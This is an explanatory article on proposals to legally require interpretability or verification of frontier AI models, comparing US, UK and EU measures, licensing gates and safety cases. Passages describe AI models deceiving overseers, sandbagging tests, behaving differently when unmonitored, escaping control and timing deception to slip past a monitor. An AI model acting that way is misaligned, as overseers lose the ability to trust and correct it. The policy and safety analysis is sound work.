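# Proposals to legally require interpretability or verifiability of frontier AI models

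## What it would mean to require that an AI model be understood

A legal requirement that AI models be understood would let a developer release a model only if people can understand how it turns inputs into outputs (interpretability) or verify what it will do (verifiability). It would apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which legislators usually identify by the computing power used in training and the size of the developer. Proposals this demanding are rare. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer can comply with such laws even if nobody understands its model.

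### Why a trained model is opaque

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that nobody can check a large language model the way an engineer can check ordinary software. His example is a food-delivery app that lets customers tip the driver. The app does this because a programmer wrote code for tipping, and an engineer can read that code and compare it with what was requested.

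A language model is a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the total, typically after a step such as turning negative totals into zero. Programmers write the code for this arithmetic but not the weights, which start out random. A training program then feeds the network a stretch of text, compares its guess at the next word with the actual next word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After a great many rounds, the network can write fluent prose and working code, and the developer has a file of billions of numbers. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending federal bill, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how an input becomes an output.

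A frontier model is opaque even to its developer, who can print out every weight, because no weight corresponds to anything a person asked for. A company may want its model to refuse to help with a nerve agent, and the finished model may well refuse, but no line in the file can be checked against what the company wanted. The refusal results from a vast number of multiplications, many of which are also used in writing recipes and fixing spreadsheets. Amodei's co-founder Chris Olah often says that these systems are "grown more than they are built".

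Examining single units is of limited help. Some respond to one recognisable thing, but Anthropic's researchers found that the vast majority respond to a mixture of words and concepts, because the network represents more concepts than it has units, which researchers call superposition. A technique from signal processing, the sparse autoencoder, can separate some of these mixtures into cleaner "features". Anthropic used it to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model. Amodei guessed that even a small model may hold a billion or more, which would mean the researchers had found about 3 percent.

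### Four meanings of "transparency"

Politicians and engineers both ask for transparent AI, and often they are not asking for the same thing.

Some proposals would require disclosure about the developer and its work. One is the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Its sponsor, Rep. Don Beyer, complained that people commonly describe these models as a "black box", which FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models* takes to mean that users don't know why a model gives a particular response. The bill would have the Federal Trade Commission require developers to report on their training data, benchmark results, known limitations and computing power. This information is useful, but it wouldn't tell users why the model gave a particular response.

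When a bank turns down a customer for a loan, the customer wants an explanation of a single output. US lending rules partly meet this demand. According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position in 2023 that a lender who denies credit because of someone's spending must identify the specific behaviour that triggered the denial. Developers can try to provide a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces afterwards. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between post-hoc explanation and an understanding of how the model works to a 2018 paper by Lipton. A post-hoc explanation may be clear and plausible but lack faithfulness, the degree to which it matches the computation that produced the output.

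The same doubt applies to a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that, for models that act over many steps, companies will probably meet their explanation duties in a more modest way, by reconstructing inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes.

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by identifying the internal features and computations that cause it. Amodei gives the example of a model asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic's researchers found that a feature for Dallas triggers one for Texas through a "located within" circuit (a group of connected features), and that Texas together with "capital" triggers Austin. Researchers can test this causal claim by intervening in the network. If they suppress the Texas feature and put one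 for California in its place, the answer should change to Sacramento. Orgad and colleagues' standard is that the intervention should produce the change the explanation predicts and leave unrelated behaviour unchanged.

Formal verification is even stricter, requiring a mathematical proof that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range. For example, a toy network might have one unit that computes max(0, 2x − 1), where x can be any number from 0 to 1. The output never exceeds 1, because 2x − 1 rises with x and reaches exactly 1 at x = 1. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, while a tester could try only some of them. But someone must first write the property in symbols, which is easy for "at most 1" and very hard for "never deceives anyone".

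Proving something about a network is different from understanding it. A computer could produce a proof without helping anyone understand why the network behaves as it does, and a researcher who has followed the Dallas circuit still can't guarantee anything about the model's answer to the next question. Writers on policy nonetheless conflate these meanings. *Transparent AI* (2025) opens its policy survey by claiming that governments are mandating interpretability, and its examples include a White House blueprint that calls for notice and explanation. The same survey also notes that most regulatory documents don't specify how to evaluate explainability or which metrics to use.

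### Verification as proof and verification as audit

"Verification" causes even more confusion, because it suggests proof to a computer scientist but in recent bills means an independent audit, in which an outside body reviews a developer's tests, safeguards and claims. The FRONTIER Act's "Independent verification" section would require the largest developers to retain a licensed outside organisation to assess whether their safety framework, governance, monitoring and risk mitigation are adequate. California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, uses the term the same way. In the text that GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, an "independent verification organization" is an AI auditor that a state agency has designated as expert in assessing risk. No developer has to hire one, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary.

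An auditor could use interpretability tools, or a proof where one exists. Under both texts the auditing body proposes its own metrics and methods when it applies, so a demand for mechanistic evidence could be introduced without a new statute, but neither text requires it. The client gets a professional judgement about a company's precautions, which may be very good but can miss an input that nobody thought of.

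### The parts of a rule

Whichever sense of transparency a rule uses, it must specify which models it covers, what the developer must show, what evidence counts, who judges that evidence, and what happens if the developer fails. A hypothetical model called Heron illustrates how much each of these choices matters. Its developer earns $1 billion a year and has spent $4 billion on AI over the past three years. Suppose the law forbids release until the developer has shown that Heron has no mechanism for deceiving the people who oversee it.

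The FRONTIER Act covers models above a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. California's existing frontier law uses the same threshold, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. Say Heron's original training run took 9 × 10^25 operations and later reinforcement learning (training by reward) took another 3 × 10^25. The first run alone would fall below the threshold, but the FRONTIER Act counts both, and the total of 1.2 × 10^26 brings Heron in. California's heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, so they would apply to Heron's maker. The federal bill requires a licensed outside assessment only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending across three years, so Heron's maker would be exempt. Legislators use these thresholds as a stand-in for how much harm a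 model could do. They don't measure opacity, and many small networks are just as hard to interpret.

The invented rule is hard to satisfy because it requires the developer to show that a mechanism is absent. If it required only disclosure, the company could publish its documents and release Heron. Orgad and colleagues call the problem of making credible claims that a mechanism is absent "largely unsolved", even for models whose weights are public. A drafter could write a narrower rule, for instance one requiring the developer to identify the circuits that lead Heron to follow harmful instructions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* supports this approach. It describes full mechanistic understanding of models that act over long periods as far beyond current capabilities, but targeted work on safety-critical mechanisms as tractable in the near term. A company could perhaps obey the narrower rule, but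 most of Heron would remain unexplained.

Suppose next that the developer's researchers find a feature that activates whenever Heron makes a false statement in their tests. A regulator shouldn't accept this on its own, since the feature might merely accompany the falsehoods. The intervention test from the Dallas case would be better evidence. But even a sound finding about what a network represents may have little practical use. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that mechanistic methods failed to correct a language model's errors even though its internal representations were near perfect, and recommends that regulators ask for empirical evidence that the tools help people detect and correct errors. A planted-flaw trial is one way to get such evidence. Amodei describes one at Anthropic in which a "red team" deliberately put an alignment problem into a model and several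 "blue teams" looked for it. Multiple blue teams succeeded, and some made productive use of interpretability tools. Heron's developer could run the same exercise for a regulator. The result would be decent evidence, though a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose in training.

Whoever judges all this needs Heron's weights. Most interpretability methods require direct access to weights and activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs), as Orgad and colleagues point out, and frontier developers often keep both private. Orgad and colleagues also note that people outside the field often lack the expertise to use the methods. A rule could let the developer judge its own model, but then the assessment wouldn't be independent. A rule that relies on an agency or outside auditors has to secure access for them and find people who can use it.

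If Heron's maker failed to meet the rule, a single fine of $1 million, the most California's law allows per violation, would cost it a tenth of a percent of its annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act has the same figure for breaches of its transparency duties but counts each day as a separate violation, so a year-long breach would cost $365 million, over a third of revenue. A ban on release would cost more still. The developer might fail because the model does contain something deceptive, or because the science can't yet show whether it does. The invented rule treats the two cases alike, which is hard to defend unless one thinks ignorance about a powerful system is itself a hazard.

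### The case for a mandate, and what Amodei asked for

The argument for such a rule is that tests can miss things. Testers try a sample of inputs, and users will later supply others. Amodei notes that there are a huge number of possible jailbreaks, the tricks users employ to get round a model's safeguards, and that the only way to find one is by trial. Deceit is a harder problem, because testers can't trust the behaviour they observe. He compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him. The answer may be informative, but nobody would rely on it. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of catching tendencies to lie, seek power or give way to jailbreaks, however the model behaves in tests.

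In "The Urgency of Interpretability", Dario Amodei wrote that it would be "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work", referring to AI systems he thought could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. But in the same essay he opposed mandating interpretability, "at least at this stage", because the practice was too young and it wasn't even clear what a law should require companies to do. He instead favored light-touch rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also called for more research and for export controls on chips, which he hoped would give democracies a lead of a year or two that they could use to make interpretability work.

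In April 2025, Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within five to ten years, that is, by 2030 to 2035. Anthropic's internal goal was to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. If Anthropic misses that goal and Amodei's longer estimate holds, a mandate in force when the powerful systems arrive would require something developers cannot yet do, and it would act as a ban for several years. Some people would welcome a ban, but Amodei was not proposing one, and he doubted that any slowdown was possible, even among companies in democratic countries.

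In a footnote to the essay, Amodei says he wants interpretability to serve as an independent check, like an exam whose questions the student hasn't seen. He warns developers against training a model on the results, because the model may then learn to appear free of problems when tested. If the law made release depend on passing an interpretability test, every company would have a reason to train its model until it passed, even if the tools were good. A regulator would have to watch how the developer used the test as well as the final score.

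Amodei has interests on both sides. A mandate would bind his company, Anthropic, but he also wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, and a company with a head start might benefit from a rule that its rivals can't meet. In a 2026 essay, he describes transparency as the right approach "at that time" and says the evidence it produced could later help legislators target the most concerning risks, if and when those became more definite. So his 2025 objection was mostly about timing, and it gets weaker as the tools improve.

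## Licences and government power to block a release

By June 2026, Anthropic no longer considered transparency sufficient. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous deployments, but its proposal wouldn't require anyone to understand a model before release. A rule that did require understanding would need similar authority, because otherwise a developer could fail to meet it and release the model anyway.

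Governments can control releases through licensing or through a power to block them. Under a licensing system, or pre-deployment gate, the developer has to wait until an official approves the release. Under a blocking power, the developer can go ahead unless an official stops it. When nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, it can therefore be released under a blocking power but not under a licensing system.

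### How a pre-deployment gate works

A licensing law has to define which event needs permission. If it requires a licence only for release, a model could do damage before the developer needs one. In July 2026, an agent running on an unreleased model broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The law could instead require a licence for internal use, or even for the start of training, but at the start of training the developer would have to supply evidence about a model that doesn't exist yet. The law also has to specify which updates need a new application, because developers revise their models often.

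Heron's developer would then apply by filing its test results, a description of its safeguards and a claim about what Heron won't do, and by giving examiners access to the weights. The examiners would check the claim, ideally with tests the developer hasn't seen.

The agency could approve a release, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a limit on which customers may use the model. An agency with no deadline can refuse by doing nothing, but if silence past a deadline counts as approval, an understaffed agency will let models through unexamined.

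A developer refused a licence could appeal, and its chances would depend on whether the court re-examines the evidence or only asks whether the agency acted reasonably. Few judges are equipped to settle a dispute about features and circuits, so the agency's view would probably prevail in most technical cases. The agency would also need a way to withdraw approval if Heron behaved differently in use. Withdrawal would work if customers used Heron through the developer's servers, but not if the developer had published the weights, because people would already have copies.

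### A UK certificate for interpretability

The most literal proposal for such a gate is a short, unsigned and undated online outline for a UK "Interpretability Readiness Level" certificate. It has no official standing. It mentions DeepSeek and OpenAI's rollout of the video generator Sora, which suggests that it dates from late 2024 or later.

The outline addresses a gap in UK law. People in Britain can use foreign models over the internet, and no statute stops a high-risk model unless it is part of a regulated service or product, such as a medical device. Under the proposal, Parliament would pass a short enabling Act, and ministers would fill in the detail through secondary legislation. The controls would cover models that meet the EU's definition of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Providers would have to supply extra evidence for systems that start tasks on their own, modify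 themselves, delegate work or carry goals from one task to another.

A provider would have to show causal control over the model's high-risk components. For Heron, an examiner might apply the intervention test from the Dallas example to a feature linked to deception. But the examiner can only intervene on components that somebody has identified. If some of the deception depends on other components, a successful test would not show that the provider can control all of it.

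The deception checks include a search for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. The outline also lists "oversight transformations" and "irrelevant-task canaries" without defining them. The first presumably means changing the signs that the model is being watched to see whether its behaviour changes. The second may mean adding tasks unrelated to the test, on which an honest model should have no reason to act differently.

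Examiners would also check whether the results hold on unfamiliar inputs. To stop developers from training models to pass, examiners would keep the tests secret, rotate them, and bring in red teams from several organisations. This partly answers Amodei's worry that a model might learn to look free of problems, though a developer that applies repeatedly will learn something from each refusal.

Examiners would study the weights in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment, with read-only access. This may not be enough, because suppressing a feature requires running Heron and altering its activations. "Read-only" would therefore have to allow such experiments while preventing anyone from copying or changing the stored weights.

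If the evidence were incomplete, unreliable or easy to game, the provider would not get a certificate. It could then offer British users only a model weak enough to fall outside the rule, or block them altogether. If the provider ignored the refusal, the authorities could order app stores, payment firms and search engines to restrict the service and, as a last resort, order internet providers to cut off access.

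Read strictly, the refusal rule would keep every current frontier model out of the UK. Amodei estimated that researchers had found only a few percent of one model's features, so any honest application would be incomplete. The outline sets no pass mark because it describes a project that would design the approval process. A usable version would have to specify how much coverage is enough, and for which components.

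A government could also keep the power to block a release without requiring interpretability. Countries license surgeons without knowing how their brains work, relying instead on exams, supervision, liability and the power to revoke licences. A licence for Heron could work similarly if it covered a specific use, since a model that does one task well may fail at a closely related one. The comparison is weakest on deception, because regulators have very little experience with deception by models, compared with centuries of experience with people.

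The British government has so far taken a milder approach. Its September 2025 roadmap, which Whittaker summarises in *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance*, aims to grow a market of outside firms that assess AI systems.

### Enacted laws and pending bills

The table compares the outline with the main American and European measures as of December 2026. Only the outline would require evidence from inside the model.

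| Measure | Trigger | Standard | Evidence | Who decides | Legal status | Evidence from inside the model required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK certificate outline | EU systemic-risk definition | Control over high-risk components; checks for deception | Interventions, withheld tests, enclave access | Accredited auditors; certifying body unspecified | Unsigned; no official standing | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Developer's own published framework | Framework, transparency and incident reports | Developer | In force since January 2026 | No |
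| New York RAISE Act | Large developers' frontier models | Developer's own framework | Framework, disclosures, incident reports | Developer | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier models, on similar lines to California | Developer's own framework | Framework, disclosures, incident reports | Developer | Enacted | None reported |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Presumed systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Assess and mitigate systemic risk | Evaluations, adversarial tests, incident reports | Provider; Commission can step in | In force; Commission can enforce since August 2026 | No, but the Commission can demand access |
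| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 operations | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Framework, audits, licensed assessment of the largest developers | Developer; Commerce Secretary in an emergency | Pending in House committee | No, but verifiers may use it |
| Anthropic's June framework | Over 10^25 operations, plus $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion R&D | No significant risk of catastrophic harm | Tests, risk reports, independent evaluation | Developer, unless government blocks | Company proposal | No |
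| Anthropic's October draft bill | Largest developers | No imminent risk above a set level of harm | Tests, reports, registered evaluators | Developer, unless a federal judge halts the model | Private draft; Anthropic plans to revise it | None reported |

California's approach relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, credits this approach with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban.

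The EU AI Act doesn't require providers to get approval before releasing a model, but after release the European Commission can demand access to the model and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. The Act's provisions on explaining decisions concern how people use high-risk systems and don't require anyone to understand a model before its release.

The FRONTIER Act would license auditors but not developers. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, an auditor seeking a licence would have to convince a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security that it is independent of the industry. Each of the largest developers would have to give its auditor access to its records and systems and accept a report at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to say how it will fix any weaknesses, and the auditor would have another seven to judge whether the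 fixes are adequate.

A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone understands how it works, so a useful enough model could pass despite considerable risk. However, the Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete, so verifiers might have to adopt interpretability tools if these began catching dangers that ordinary tests miss. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verification, praises the bill for keeping particular test methods out of the statute.

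A bad report would have limited consequences, however. The bill penalises a developer that refuses access or fails to file its response, but it doesn't directly penalise one that leaves a weakness unrepaired. The Under Secretary's regulations could still require corrective action. Fathom wants the government to have more ways to push companies to fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

Heron's maker is too small to need a licensed verifier, but it would need an annual outside audit of whether it follows its own framework. It would also need a current disclosure statement, because the bill bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without one. This is the bill's only outright precondition of that kind. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the company could meet the requirement by filling in a form and paying a fee.

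### Emergency blocking powers

The FRONTIER Act would give the government a stronger power for emergencies, which it could use against Heron. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must cause this harm by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

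Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order against Heron on 1 March. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. If the developer asks on 11 March and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, the decision comes on 10 April. The provisional order lasts at most 45 days, until 15 April, so the Secretary then has five days to issue a final order or let the provisional order expire. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.

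Defying an order could cost Heron $10 million a day, which would equal its annual revenue after 100 days. Anyone who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The Secretary would need a finding of danger to suspend Heron, and couldn't suspend it just because nobody understands it. Interpretability evidence could support that finding, and if the Secretary had already published relevant methods, the bill would require a technical assessment using them. A provisional order could come before any such assessment.

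Anthropic's October 2026 draft would give the executive less power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The threshold of harm is similar, but the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

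Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. Other safety advocates were angrier and argued that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Within days Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the government intervene later still. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, and companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The incident would have to occur outside structured testing and involve a system offered to others, so Broadband Breakfast asks whether the bill would cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

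None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' bill history. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, was hoping for a November hearing. By the end of November, his Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, was reworking the bill and might advance it without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only weaker state laws, while the original would displace the California, New York and Illinois statutes, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists as the original bill's targets.

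Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but their 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. President Trump prefers industry "self-policing". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the safety accord he signed with AI executives in September as voluntary.

### Earlier licensing plans and stricter ones

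Licensing was a fairly mainstream idea in 2023. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured creating an agency to license the most capable AI systems. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models if they tested models before deployment, managed risks and reported incidents. In 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a model bill under which a new federal agency would issue permits for the riskiest AI work and hold emergency powers. Neither the senators' plan nor the model bill became law, and neither made understanding a model's internals the main condition of a licence.

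Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme for advanced models, and nobody could deploy such a model without complying. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. Government scientists could use that access for interpretability work. But while developers must take part in the programme, the bill doesn't require a model to pass an interpretability test before release.

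In his 2025 essay "Keep the Future Human", Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes capping the computing power used to train and run AI and imposing the strictest rules on systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A regulator would have to approve the safety plan for such a system before training. Before deployment, the developer would have to make a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, showing that the risk of major harm stays within an authorised limit. That argument could well include an understanding of the system or a proof.

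*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently prohibit AI systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models. Sanders's office announced the plan on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the two introduced the bill that month.

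Sanders had already proposed a less direct route to government approval of AI releases in March 2026, when he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the US Senate. The bill would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passes protective laws. Gizmodo reports that those laws would have to include government review and approval of AI systems before release. The published summaries of his two bills do not specify a test of how well a model is understood, so the new regulator or a later Congress would have to decide whether to include one.

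Procurement rules would be a much gentler measure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argues that unreliable and insecure AI could hold back adoption in high-stakes settings. A government that agreed could favour models with good interpretability evidence when it buys AI for those settings. This wouldn't protect the public from a dangerous release, because Heron's maker could still sell to everyone else. But it would reward companies for work that governments can't yet mandate. States could do this even under the original FRONTIER Act, which leaves them free to set rules for their own purchases.

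### Three objections to a gate

A law that lets the government block a model's release might be unconstitutional in the United States. Courts there are deeply suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping speech before it is published. In 1999 a federal appeals court held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that requiring a licence to export encryption source code was a prior restraint, but the court later withdrew that opinion for a rehearing that never settled the question. If source code is speech, a developer can argue that model weights are too, and that an agency deciding which models people may use is censoring speech.

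One reply is that weights communicate little to anyone, so the opacity that motivates an interpretability rule also weakens the claim that the weights are speech. The text a model writes is a harder case, because people do read it. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. That ruling doesn't bind other courts, and higher courts may disagree.

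Good procedure can also help a power to block releases survive a court challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed a state to license films only if the censor had to decide quickly, go to court and prove its case there, and the court had to rule promptly. Anthropic's draft fits this pattern well because the government has to persuade a judge first. The FRONTIER Act fits it less well. The Secretary bears the burden at the hearing, but that hearing is held within the Secretary's own department. Constitutional claims can go to court earlier, but ordinary challenges must wait for a final order. To challenge that order, the developer has to sue, and the judge can only consider whether it was unlawful or arbitrary.

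A兼release requirement modelled on the UK certificate would be the most vulnerable to challenge in an American court, because the developer carries the burden of proof and a refusal could last until the science improves. Its defenders could point out that an interpretability test does not depend on what a model says, and that courts give more latitude to permit systems that do not regulate content. That argument is reasonable if some developers can pass the test, but less convincing if none can.

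A second objection is that licensing protects large companies from competition. Incumbents can pay for lawyers and auditors and withstand months of delay, and people are suspicious of Anthropic's role in drafting a bill that would govern its own market. The usual reply is that thresholds exempt small firms. The thresholds are high, and a company that spends $1 billion on AI research can afford an audit.

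The reply is weaker for an interpretability gate, because passing one depends on scarce expertise. Heron's maker might have the money but still be unable to hire people who can find a deception feature, while a rival with its own interpretability team passes easily. Public funding for shared tools and independent evaluators would reduce that advantage. Raising the thresholds would also help smaller firms, but it would reduce safety. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them, so if training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could fall below them.

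The third objection, a plausible one, is that officials could use the power to punish companies they dislike. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June the federal government forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports. Both happened before Congress had passed any federal AI law, so a statute could limit the government's power as well as add to it. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days and publish any final order.

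The Secretary is still a political appointee and could issue a provisional order even if the Under Secretary disagreed. Requiring a judge, as Anthropic proposes, protects companies better but delays action when the danger is real.

Favouritism may be the bigger problem with a blocking power. AP reports that Trump sees the AI industry as an engine of the stock market and has bristled at anything that might hinder it. A Secretary who shared that view could ignore a verifier's warning and leave Heron on sale. If Heron needed a licence, it would stay off the market until the agency approved it. That protects the public from a lax official, but it also lets a hostile one block the developer by doing nothing.

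## Making developers prove safety before deployment

An agency that licenses AI models could require affirmative safety, meaning that a developer must show that risk is below a set level before going ahead. If the developer can't show this, the model stays off the market, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. Understanding the model is one way to meet the rule, and the less a developer can establish by testing, the more it needs that understanding.

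### Thresholds set by a regulator

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators list the categories of risk and set the highest acceptable probability for each. Its example figures are 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and for AI systems escaping human control, 1 in 10,000 for widespread discrimination, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

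Proposals for a numerical risk limit borrow the idea partly from nuclear power, where developers must show that a reactor design's expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years. The example figures for AI, such as 1 in 100,000, have no time period, so a regulator would have to choose between a yearly limit for each developer and a limit for each model. If ten developers each just meet a yearly limit of 1 in 100,000, their combined risk is about 1 in 10,000 a year. If the limit applies to each model instead, and each developer releases five models a year, the combined risk is about 1 in 2,000.

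It would also need a way to estimate the risk. Nuclear engineers can estimate it from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but a language model has no comparable parts. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) judged that methods were too new for good quantitative analysis of the risk from general-purpose AI. For now, any estimate would rely heavily on expert judgement.

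### The evidence a developer could offer

Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence about a model's behaviour, its internals and its training, along with evidence about the company.

Behavioural evidence gets stronger as the tests become more numerous, varied and representative of real use. Developers can also test the training method, such as with a "sandwiching" experiment, where a novice helps train a model on a task and an expert then checks the result. The method has failed if the model has learned to give answers that merely look right to the novice. OpenAI ran a version in which a GPT-2-sized model supervised the training of the much stronger GPT-4, to simulate people supervising a model more capable than themselves.

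For evidence about a model's internals, a regulator could ask the developer to predict what the model will do in new situations. The regulator could also give the developer 100 models that behave identically on a chosen set of inputs, including an unknown number trained to disobey when unmonitored. The developer would have to identify those models by examining their internals. Evidence about training could include a mathematical guarantee built into the system from the start. The developer would also have to show that it can protect the model's weights from theft, that its staff take safety seriously, and that it can respond to an emergency.

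Wasil and colleagues treat a poorly understood part of a system as a source of risk in itself. They quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, whose seals had eroded on earlier flights without causing a disaster. Feynman argued that those flights did not guarantee that the next one would be safe, because nobody fully understood the erosion.

The paper is less clear about whether developers should have to understand their systems. Its conclusion describes affirmative evidence as showing that "model developers understand how systems work" and have adequate safeguards. But its detailed recommendations say only that regulators *could* require evidence about a model's internals, and the paper acknowledges that mechanistic interpretability had not yet produced a finding that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Nobody could have satisfied a statute that strictly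 followed the conclusion in June 2024, whereas one that followed the recommendations would have let developers rely on other evidence.

### Claim, argument and evidence

The developer would present its evidence in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Aguirre's plan calls for. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this argument as one that must be defensible and apply to a given context. Test results alone are not enough, because the safety case must explain why they show that the system is safe enough.

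Suppose Heron's developer claims that Heron deceives its overseers undetected in fewer than 1 in 100 million coding tasks for business customers. The developer argues that Heron attempts deception in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks, and that a separate monitoring program misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. Multiplying these rates gives 1 in 100 million. The developer supports the first rate with a large set of test runs, and the second by planting deceptive outputs and counting how many the monitor catches.

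The argument could fail even if both sets of results are accurate, because multiplying them assumes that Heron's real attempts are as easy to catch as the planted ones. If Heron can tell what the monitor will miss, and attempts deception only in those cases, undetected deception could occur in as many as 1 in 100,000 tasks, a thousand times the claimed rate. A good examiner would question this assumption. Knowing what causes Heron to deceive would help to settle it in a way that more planted examples probably wouldn't.

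The claim also covers only one use. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers normally draw a boundary around the system and argue that it is safe under stated operating conditions. They usually focus on intended use and leave out deliberate abuse. This works well enough for a driverless shuttle on a fixed route, but Heron's customers can ask it for almost anything, and some will try to misuse it. Long thinks it is unclear whether these methods work for advanced AI at all. Heron's developer could narrow the claim to coding, but it would then have to stop customers from using Heron for anything else.

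### What a clean test record can show

Suppose the developer runs Heron n times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

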